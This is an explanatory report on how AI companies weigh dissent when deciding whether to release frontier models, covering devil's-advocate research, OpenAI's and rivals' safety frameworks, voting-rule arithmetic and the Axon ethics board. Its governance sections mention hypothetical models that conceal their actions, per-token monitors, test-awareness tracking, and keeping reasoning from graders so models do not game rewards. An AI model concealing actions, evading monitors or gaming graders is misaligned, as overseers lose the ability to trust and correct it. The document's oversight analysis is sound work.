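Escalation of commitment may be harder to prevent than a bad first choice, because the group has to reverse its own decision. Suppose a developer has spent $300 million on a training run that needs another $100 million, and the model then shows signs of deception. If executives now expect the finished model to be worth only $80 million, they should stop, because the $300 million is gone either way.

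In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. They then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

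The assigned role seems to have helped in the escalation experiment, which complicates a common reading of the research. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021) write in *Group-level integrative complexity* that dissent generally helps only when it is real, because people do not take faked dissent seriously. The role may have given members with real doubts permission to keep raising them round after round, when someone without a formal role might have given up. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but a company partway through a troubled training run could reasonably include people who already doubt the run and also give someone the job of challenging it.

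### The case for a devil's advocate

Older research is more favourable to the technique. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe similar benefits for groups, both from devil's advocates and from *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic also presents a counterproposal.

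The results conflict mainly because these researchers used a different comparison. They compared a devil's advocate with no critic, often using an expert's unchallenged recommendation as the baseline, whereas Nemeth and the German researchers compared a devil's advocate with real disagreement. So an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

The tasks also differed. In a 1984 experiment by Schwenk, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received their critique of a company's strategy in writing or on videotape. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) points out that earlier studies usually gave everyone identical information. A critic can help people make better use of facts they already have, but that does not show that a critic can get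 them to share facts their colleagues lack. In an AI company, the security team, the people who train the model and the people who test it may each know of a different problem.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested the effect of a devil's advocate on groups whose members had to share clues to solve a murder mystery. They asked one member of some groups to question assumptions, probe the others' thinking and encourage them to think differently (Roberto 2012, *Devil's Advocates*). Those groups made better choices than groups that discussed the case freely.

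The devil's advocate in that experiment had broad instructions and did not have to attack a particular option. That may have helped, because a question such as "How do we know he was there?" can prompt someone to share a clue they have kept back. Roberto says that in his other research, devil's advocates worked better when they encouraged people to explore new options than when they only found faults. He and his colleagues did not observe the devil's advocates at work, so they cannot say which questions helped.

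The result is also fragile. Coffeng and colleagues say that the improvement in decisions was small and came from a subset of 25 groups, too few for a firm conclusion. Waddell and colleagues expect less benefit on tasks where the best answer is harder to find. In their study, groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. This undermines the usual reason for preferring an assigned critic, which is that the role is supposed to prevent such conflict.

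### More facts without better decisions

Some of the remaining conflict comes from what researchers measured. In the 2006 experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, each member of a three-person group argued for each of three options in turn, whatever they preferred. The groups worked through four cases and shared more facts than groups that talked freely. With practice, they also shared more of the facts that only one member knew, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

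Groups tend to make better decisions when members share information that only they have. Nicholson cites a research review that found a correlation of 0.56 between how much of this information members shared and the quality of the group's decision. That correlation is large, but it leaves about two-thirds of the variation in decision quality unexplained, and a group can hear a fact and still give it too little weight.

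Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, trained groups to avoid common biases. Trained groups discussed more information and were less biased towards their first preferences, but they did not make better decisions. Decision quality depended on how individual members evaluated the information, and showed no relationship to how the group discussed it. Real disagreement made members' evaluations less biased, and it improved decisions in untrained groups.

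An AI company should therefore be cautious about judging a devil's advocate by how lively the meeting was or how many risks appeared in the minutes. It would learn more by asking each member privately, before and after the discussion, how likely they think a serious failure is.

### Choosing and organising the advisers

The experiments most directly support choosing advisers who already hold different views. The researchers could do this because they asked people about the decision before forming the groups. A company's standing committee has fixed members, who may all agree about a particular release. A company could imitate the experiments by privately asking a larger pool of qualified staff about each release, then including some who would release the model and some who would hold it back. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test such a pool.

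Mills says that Anthropic and OpenAI already employ many people who doubt that the companies' unreleased models are safe. The companies may need to give dissenters a place in the discussion more than they need to recruit them. Choosing people from different backgrounds is not enough, because they may still agree. In her interview with Schlitz, Nemeth gives the example of a presidential cabinet that is mixed by sex and ethnicity but whose members all share the president's ideology. Business Standard's extract recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge, and Klocke lists explicit expert roles among the few methods that have improved decisions on hidden-profile tasks.

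Collecting judgements before a discussion plausibly helps, because it records disagreement before a majority can discourage it. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. However, the German experimenters, who collected private judgements to form their groups, did not test what happens without that step. Showing those judgements to everyone may even do harm. Klocke cites an experiment in which simply learning the other members' preferences led to worse decisions.

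A chair could instead collect the judgements privately and ask members to share their evidence before anyone makes a recommendation. Klocke describes two studies that measured whether groups made better decisions when told to discuss information before preferences, and only one found an improvement.

One good reason to rotate the critic's role is that someone who has to defend a release throughout a meeting may never mention a serious flaw that only they know about. Greitemeyer and colleagues rotated the roles within each discussion for this reason, and also to stop members from becoming attached to an assigned position. They tested rotation as part of a larger procedure, so their results don't show whether it works better than a fixed role. They also cite *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), an experiment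 with middle managers, as evidence that such techniques become more effective with experience. A company that gives the role to a new person at every meeting could lose that benefit.

The evidence for having more than one dissenter is weak. In the pilot-hiring experiment, groups in which one member disagreed with the other two succeeded in 20 of 46 cases. Groups in which all three members had different preferences succeeded in 18 of 42, almost the same rate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still recommend the wider range of views, partly because members of real organisations often keep their disagreements to themselves. A committee with two dissenters still hears an objection if one of them stays silent.

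Brodbeck and colleagues tested a way to organise a discussion once people disagree. Two people begin, two more join one at a time, and the group summarises the discussion before each new person joins. Each condition had 12 groups of four students, and each group wrote a joint statement on a social and political question with no correct answer. Disagreement led groups to recognise more points of view, and the summaries helped them connect those views and consider trade-offs. The researchers scored how complex the reasoning was, so the experiment does not show that the conclusions were wiser.

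Nemeth suggests that when everyone agrees, someone should write a case against the decision. In the interview, she gives the example of Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing about why a planned purchase is wrong and then answer questions about it. She calls this about as close to real dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter. The approach is promising because the writer has to think through the opposing case. An AI system could perhaps draft one too, but the only support she offers for the approach is one firm's practice.

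### How a release committee differs

Students choosing an imaginary pilot had no jobs, investors or rivals to worry about. In the 2006 experiment, they also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each group member had different information. They had no time limit, although an experimenter prompted them to finish after 45 minutes. A release committee cannot be sure that its evidence contains the right answer, and it may not know which member is missing an important fact.

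Coffeng and colleagues gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who worked in groups of three to choose among three candidates for a management job. Despite their experience, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate. When at least two members of a group started out preferring the same candidate, the group chose that candidate in 29 of 35 cases.

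About half the groups used a procedure meant to improve the discussion. In some of these groups, members drew cards that assigned them a candidate to represent, and in others they filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses. The best candidate was chosen by 3 of the 21 groups that used a procedure and 5 of the 21 that didn't. The difference could easily have been chance, and the procedure depended on which meeting people attended, so the groups were not fully comparable. But members who used a procedure rated themselves higher on weighing the pros and cons, at 6.0 out of 7 compared with 5.4. An assigned critic could similarly make a release committee more satisfied with how carefully it deliberated without making it more likely to notice a danger.

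The board members also got little help from real disagreement. When one member initially preferred the best candidate, the group chose that candidate in only 2 of 16 cases, compared with 62 per cent among the German students. In seven of those 16 groups, all three members had started with different preferences, and none of the seven chose the best candidate. These numbers are too small to overturn the earlier result, but they give reason to doubt that a lone dissenter is enough.

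Two differences in the task may explain the gap. The board members had 15 minutes, and nobody told them that their colleagues had different information. A release decision under competitive pressure probably resembles their situation more than the students'. Disagreement helped the students largely by making them talk for longer, and a deadline set by a rival's launch can shorten the discussion. A company that wants to benefit from dissent should therefore guarantee the committee a set amount of time, whatever a rival announces, and tell members that each may know something the others do not.

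In both hiring experiments, the people who argued also made the decision. At OpenAI, leadership decides after getting advice from a separate group. An executive who reads only that group's final recommendation misses the discussion that might have changed their mind.

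## How a warning travels inside an AI company

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, advises the company's leadership. Suppose an OpenAI tester finds that a model due for release in three weeks can break into well-defended computer networks and sometimes conceals what it is doing. The tester thinks the company should wait. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out how that opinion would reach someone who can stop the release.

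### From test result to recommendation

OpenAI starts a review when a new or changed deployment has "a plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not cover. Every frontier model meant for outside customers qualifies. An agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) qualifies even if only staff will use it, provided it substantially advances what AI can do. An old model can also qualify if OpenAI changes how it can be used, for example by publishing its weights. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to review, so it has some control over what it reviews.

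The framework covers only severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The tester's first finding clearly belongs under cybersecurity, but concealment is harder to place. OpenAI lists undermining safeguards as a research category, which affects the requirements only when the model also has "High" or "Critical" ability in one of the three tracked areas. A deceptive model without such an ability would not need extra safeguards under these rules.

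Staff then prepare two reports. One, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests and any observations that affect how to interpret them. After reviewing it, the group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside laboratory. OpenAI treats a test score as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

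The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. It should also describe the limits of its information, and that description is a natural place for the tester to record that the model may be hiding its reasoning.

After reading both, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better safeguards or different conditions of release. None of these options is a plain recommendation not to release, although the second and third amount to a recommendation to hold until OpenAI meets the conditions. The group is also supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Executives are probably more willing to accept a narrow request, but the tester's advice to wait could reach them as advice to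 release the model to fewer customers.

### What leadership and the board can do

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group's recommendation, and OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". This rule prevents the group from blocking a release by never finishing its review, but it also lets leadership proceed while the group is still asking for tests.

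The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is the closest thing to a veto in the procedure. But the framework does not require leadership to consult the committee before a release, or to delay the release while the committee reviews it. A reversal can still stop a training run or close customers' accounts, but it comes too late if OpenAI has already published the model's weights.

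The first version of the framework had firmer limits. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes four levels of risk and a rule that OpenAI could deploy only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards. The board had a veto. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, and the test became whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had a technical reason for the change, since it considered rerunning capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on to be a flawed method. The change still made the tester's job harder, because the tester now has to persuade someone that the safeguards are not good enough instead of pointing to a rating.

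OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the requirements of Californian and European law, requires OpenAI to write down why it accepts a risk, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and to include the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons "may no longer hold". An adviser who loses the argument therefore has the new option of asking for a condition. The tester might ask OpenAI to reopen the decision if its monitors miss a concealed attack in a later test. The legal definition of a catastrophe is also much wider than the Preparedness Framework's, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

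For models covered by the European rules, OpenAI also promises to update its published assessment if its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Every six months, it will consider updating the reports on its most capable models, but it may skip this review if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models quickly could use that exception often.

The post of 18 November 2026 adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. According to OpenAI, staff "may" review the results with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board's committee. Review now starts at earlier steps, which previous rules treated lightly. But because the group's review is optional, a model could pass an early stage without the group seeing it.

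### What OpenAI records and publishes

OpenAI keeps the reports made to the group and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary, subject to limits on highly sensitive information, so the tester can find out whether the warning reached the group intact. An employee who thinks the company has broken its own rules can report it under a separate policy for raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate. That policy would not help the tester if leadership rejected the group's advice, because the rules allow leadership to do so.

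For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope and results of its testing and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it considers them necessary. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so the public could read the published account of a release without learning that the company's advisers had opposed it.

### A faster route during training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after the Hugging Face attack, describes a second route for dangers too urgent to wait for two reports and a committee. Simple detectors monitor a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are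 expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting the activity, so an hour could pass between the first sign and the pause. That is slow compared with the seconds its systems need to stop a job, but far quicker than a committee would be. Monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

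The teams can stop a run without proving that anything is wrong, because the burden of proof is on the people who want it to continue. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, applied the same principle to training runs that fell short of the new requirements. Staff could not continue a run until it met the requirements, however long that took.

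### The missing rewrite

OpenAI said in the August post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It does not appear to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when it introduced the governance framework in May. The Preparedness ratings were still in use on 5 November, when the company released a model rated Critical to selected customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

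The delay matters because, in the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level and committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating on 1 September, under the old framework, and described the required safeguards in the same announcement. OpenAI may have kept to the substance of its rule, but the standard appeared together with the decision it was supposed to govern, too late for an adviser to do much with it.

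### Who fills the roles

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says these terms combine continuity with fresh perspectives. They may, and a rotating chair is less likely to grow comfortable with one executive. But members who recommend a hold know that the leadership they are advising will decide within a year whether to reappoint them.

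The group also depends on whoever writes its reports. In the 2023 design, this was the Preparedness team, a separate body that studied catastrophic risks. OpenAI dissolved the team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary that does not represent the OECD's official views. This could put safety specialists closer to the models they assess, but it could also mean that people with a launch date to meet write the reports. The summary does not give enough detail to show which has happened.

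In September, the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, gained a more independent member, Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, appointed him to the committee and to its own board. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI act in people's interests. The Foundation owns a large stake in the company, so its directors share the commercial interest, though none of them is responsible for releasing products.

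According to a footnote to the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations "as a Senior Technical Advisor". That is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The recusal seems to limit only his government work, because he would have nothing to do on the committee if it applied there too. The committee gains an expert, but the government can no longer use him for its own evaluations.

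### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer more power than any member of OpenAI's advisory group has. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 2025, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and comments from staff and outside experts with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Version 3.0 replaced this text in February 2026, so details may have changed.

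Staff could report a breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. Anthropic also promised them a way to take complaints about the officer directly to board members. They need that route because an officer who helped approve a release is badly placed to investigate it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to an insider, Jared Kaplan, one of its founders and its chief science officer.

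Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a level of capability that could cause severe harm, the developers write a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, because the reviewers can refuse approval, while OpenAI's can only advise. But Google's executives also outrank the reviewers, and a veto does little to restrain releases if the reviewers share the launch team's priorities.

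| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, by reversing a decision | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions |
| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Staff and outside experts who comment on the evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently either of the two; the board and Trust must be told first | Summaries of the main evaluations and safeguards |
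| Google DeepMind (September 2025 framework) | Teams that test the model and write the safety case | Internal governance bodies | The same bodies, by refusing approval | The framework and reports on model testing |

All three companies leave the decision to people who work for them, and much of the evidence also comes from inside. Kumari reported in November, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that they still did much of their own testing even as they called for independent assessment.

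### Making the proposer prove the case

In most meetings, whoever objects has to show that something is wrong. The tester would have to prove that the new model is dangerous, perhaps in three weeks and without the staff to run more experiments. If the evidence is unclear, the release goes ahead.

A safety case reverses this. The people who want to release the model have to argue that it is safe, and they wait if an essential part of the argument lacks evidence. The difference is greatest when a model conceals its reasoning. If monitoring turns up nothing suspicious, the tester has no proof of danger, which favours release under the usual arrangement. In a safety case, the release team has to show that its monitors would have detected an attack, and the absence of alerts does little to show that.

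The argument starts from a broad claim, such as that the model will not cause severe harm by acting on its own. The team divides it into narrower, testable claims. OpenAI lists several that might support the broad claim, including that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would stop it in time, and that it has no access to the systems it would need. To test the claim about monitors, staff might train an agent to misbehave and measure how often the monitors catch it. The tester then only has to show that one necessary claim is false or untested, rather than argue about whether the model is safe in general.

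OpenAI already puts the burden of proof on the proposer in some cases. According to the OpenAI governance framework, it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level when it could not rule that out. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer should have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether the developer can reliably monitor its models.

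The company's September guidelines for training describe some of the evidence it has in mind. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several measures, including tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Another is keeping the model's written reasoning away from the automated graders that reward it, so that it does not learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores. Records of agents' actions would be kept in storage that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that even complete safety cases would be enough but thought they would greatly improve on current practice.

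In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the exercise as paperwork. An AI developer that has released a dozen models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption. The people who write a safety case usually want the project to continue, so someone who doubts the argument should have the time and access to attack it.

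Nor does the reversal remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, because somebody still has to choose how much proof is enough.

### How many objections should stop a release?

When several people review the evidence, the company also has to choose how many of them must object before it holds back the model. Suppose five reviewers each recognise a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 5 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent of one another.

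If a single objection is enough to block a model, a danger gets through only when all five advisers miss it. The chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, so the group catches 99.8 per cent of dangers. A safe model passes only if all five clear it. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 per cent, so the group blocks 22.6 per cent of safe models. The figures for the other rules are found by adding up the chances of each number of objections that would be enough. The last two columns apply the results to the 100 models in the earlier example, 90 safe and 10 unsafe.

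| Objections needed for a hold | Dangers caught | Safe models blocked | False alarms per 100 models | Missed dangers per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 22.6% | 20.4 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 83.7% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | almost none | almost none | 4.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | almost none | almost none | 8.3 |

A majority vote, which most committees would choose, misses five times as many unsafe models as a rule that holds a model after two objections, and it raises only about two fewer false alarms per 100 models. In this example, the two-objection rule is best whenever releasing an unsafe model is between about 1.5 and 65 times as bad as holding a safe one. Above that range, a single objection should be enough to hold a model. Requiring all reviewers to object is worse than asking one reviewer, who would catch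 70 per cent of unsafe models.

OpenAI's framework lets the chair decide for the group and does not specify a vote. If the chair ignores the other members, the decision reflects one reviewer's judgment instead of five. To make use of all five, the chair could agree in advance that any two objections will produce a recommendation to hold. The company could also send every such recommendation to the board's committee, whatever leadership decides.

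### When five reviewers are really one

Real reviewers are seldom independent. They read the same Capabilities Report, and if the tests behind it missed the danger, all five will probably miss it too. Kumari describes a recent Anthropic paper arguing that tests built on single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves over a long conversation. Five reviewers who rely on such a test could all miss the same behavior, however careful they are.

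Suppose that a fifth of dangerous models show nothing unusual in the shared tests, and that each reviewer has an 87.5 per cent chance of catching any of the others. Each reviewer still catches 70 per cent of all dangerous models, as before. But under the rule that one objection is enough, the reviewers together now catch only 80 per cent, down from 99.8 per cent when their mistakes were independent. Under the majority rule, they catch 79 per cent. Adding a hundred more reviewers would not raise either figure above 80 per cent. The company would do better to give one reviewer the means to run different tests, or to bring in outside assessors who can.

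Reviewers who work for the same employer also tend to make the same errors. They may have been hired for similar opinions, own shares in the same company and worry about the same boss. Some may see a danger and keep quiet. If each reviewer who recognises a danger speaks up only 60 per cent of the time, each one's chance of objecting falls from 70 to 42 per cent. A majority of five then catches 35 per cent of dangers, down from 83.7 per cent. A rule that one objection is enough still catches 93 per cent. A company that suspects its staff of keeping quiet should therefore require fewer objections, though no voting rule will help if they all stay silent for the same reason.

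### The unilateralist's curse

If any one reviewer can block a release, the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Between companies, the decision falls to the most optimistic developer, because a dangerous kind of model reaches the world as soon as one developer releases it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is a group of scientists who accidentally create a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Each of them can publish the discovery alone. Even if they all want only to do good, the one who most overestimates the benefits will publish.

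The curse follows from the table. Suppose five developers have similar models, all unsafe, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the danger. The probability that all five hold back is 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent, the same as for a committee that must agree unanimously on a hold. In the other 83.2 per cent of cases, at least one developer releases its model. No developer in this example is reckless or trying to win a race. Competition makes an unsafe release more likely, but honest mistakes are enough to cause one.

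Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share information and reasoning, and that someone who alone wants to act should often defer to the others. That person has probably overestimated the benefits of acting, just as the highest bidder in an auction has probably overestimated the value of the prize. A developer about to release a model its rivals have held back should consider whether they noticed a problem it missed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also recognise that deferring can be a mistake, since the lone dissenter is sometimes right.

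A rival's decision to hold back a model can be strong evidence that a similar model is unsafe. If one model in ten is unsafe and a reviewer of the quality assumed here clears it, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 3 per cent. If an equally good reviewer at another company has held back a similar model, the chance rises to 33 per cent. If an unsafe release is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a hold is worthwhile above 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that the two models share the same danger and that the rival held its model back for safety reasons. Companies delay products for many other reasons, so an unexplained delay is much weaker evidence.

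OpenAI's promise to publish its reasons applies to major deployments. If the Safety Advisory Group recommends a hold and leadership agrees, there may be no deployment, and so the company would have no promise to publish anything. Rivals may then never hear about the models that reviewers stopped.

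## Outside boards and assessors

A company can also take advice from people it does not employ. An outside adviser has no salary or promotion at stake, and a professor who resigns from a company's advisory board still has a university job. Outsiders should therefore find it easier than staff to recommend a hold. They may also catch problems that staff miss. In the earlier example, reviewers who shared the same tests could never catch more than 80 per cent of dangerous models. Adding an outsider whose different tests caught half of the rest would raise that limit to 90 per cent.

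Outside boards and assessors depend on what the company shows them. An outsider who read only the company's test report would not raise a problem the report left out. Outsiders also often hear of a product after staff have built it and executives have chosen a launch date, and they have no authority over anyone in the company. They may risk losing a fee, a prestigious title or access that helps their own research, since the company can usually take these away.

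Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its outside board good information and plenty of time. The board still could not stop a plan that most of its members opposed, and the company paused the plan only when they resigned.

### Axon's drone and the nine resignations

Axon's AI Ethics Board consisted of a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of them describe what they had achieved. Axon had kept face recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool that collected data from social media and supported laws on the use of number-plate readers. It had also rejected some of the board's advice, and the members accepted this because their role was only advisory.

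Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Axon proposed a small pilot program in which police would use the drone only where it might keep them from firing a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 to recommend against the program. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible program would need, and started work on a public report.

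A few weeks later a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days after the shooting, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to develop Taser drones and station them in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video. The board had never considered the drone as a response to mass shootings, and for years it had warned Axon against this kind of constant surveillance. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

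Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so unless the membership had since changed, at least one of those who resigned had been willing to let the smaller project go ahead. Axon announced the same day that it was pausing work on the drone.

The vote did not achieve this. If Axon responded to it at all, it did so by announcing a bigger plan, on which the members had never voted. The company avoided the board rather than strictly overriding its recommendation, which concerned a different use of the drone. An advisory board can do little from the inside when a company does this.

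The timing suggests that public pressure had more effect. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith says that the discussion after his announcement gave the company a deeper appreciation of the issues, and he regrets that members left before Axon could address their technical questions. But the resignations followed four days of criticism, including a public rebuke from the board itself, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the earlier criticism. The vote probably made both the rebuke and the resignations more damaging, because members could tell reporters that they had studied a far more cautious version of the plan for a year and had advised against even that.

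The members gave up their access in exchange for the pause. In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, though the company calls it independent. A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the council or copy of its rules, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website. A foundation that owned Axon shares complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council either.

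Axon did not abandon the drone either. In April 2023 the company wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Some of Sky-Hero's machines carry a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. In September 2023 an Axon spokesman told The Markup that the Taser drone was at an early stage and not for sale, and that the company was still exploring it. By then the former members had published their own report, which recommended that a human should make every decision to use force and that police should need approval from local lawmakers.

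Axon's restraint on face recognition lasted longer but also weakened. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 names. The original board could only advise, so it might not have prevented the test, but it could have told the public beforehand what Axon was considering. Its members thought that informing the public in this way was one of the most valuable things they did.

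### OpenAI's Expert Council and "adult mode"

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to advise on how its products affect people's emotions and mental health. The council began with eight members, although a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) names six. Most research psychology, psychiatry or how people use computers. OpenAI promised them regular meetings and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. It did not promise to consult them before announcing a product, or to let them publish their advice.

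Several members had advised OpenAI on parental controls before the council formally existed. OpenAI credits them with helping to decide which controls to build first and how to word the message parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI had already decided to build the controls and wanted help building them well. Adult mode was harder because the experts objected to the product itself.

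Within hours of the council's introduction, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. When OpenAI briefed the council on the project in January 2026, the members unanimously objected. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead despite its members' concerns.

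The age checks gave the members a good reason to worry. OpenAI's age-estimation system at times reportedly classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so if that rate applied to all of them, the system would have let about 12 million through, though not all of them would have looked for erotica. OpenAI could presumably have reduced the error by treating more borderline users as minors, but it would then have locked out more adults.

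Early in March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, which it had planned for the first quarter of the year. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. It still planned to release adult mode at that point. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that by 26 March OpenAI had confirmed to the Financial Times that the launch was on hold indefinitely. The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to offer the product.

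Outsiders cannot tell how much the council contributed to the hold. The research OpenAI said it wanted directly addresses the council's first objection, but some OpenAI staff had raised the same concern, and investors reportedly thought the product was too risky for the little business it would bring. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, attributes the hold mainly to OpenAI's shift towards products for businesses, which was also its reason for closing the video app Sora. He adds that OpenAI had earlier dismissed an executive who opposed adult mode, citing an unrelated reason that she disputes. OpenAI kept the plan in January, when the outside objection came from the council, and put it on hold once the commercial case had weakened too.

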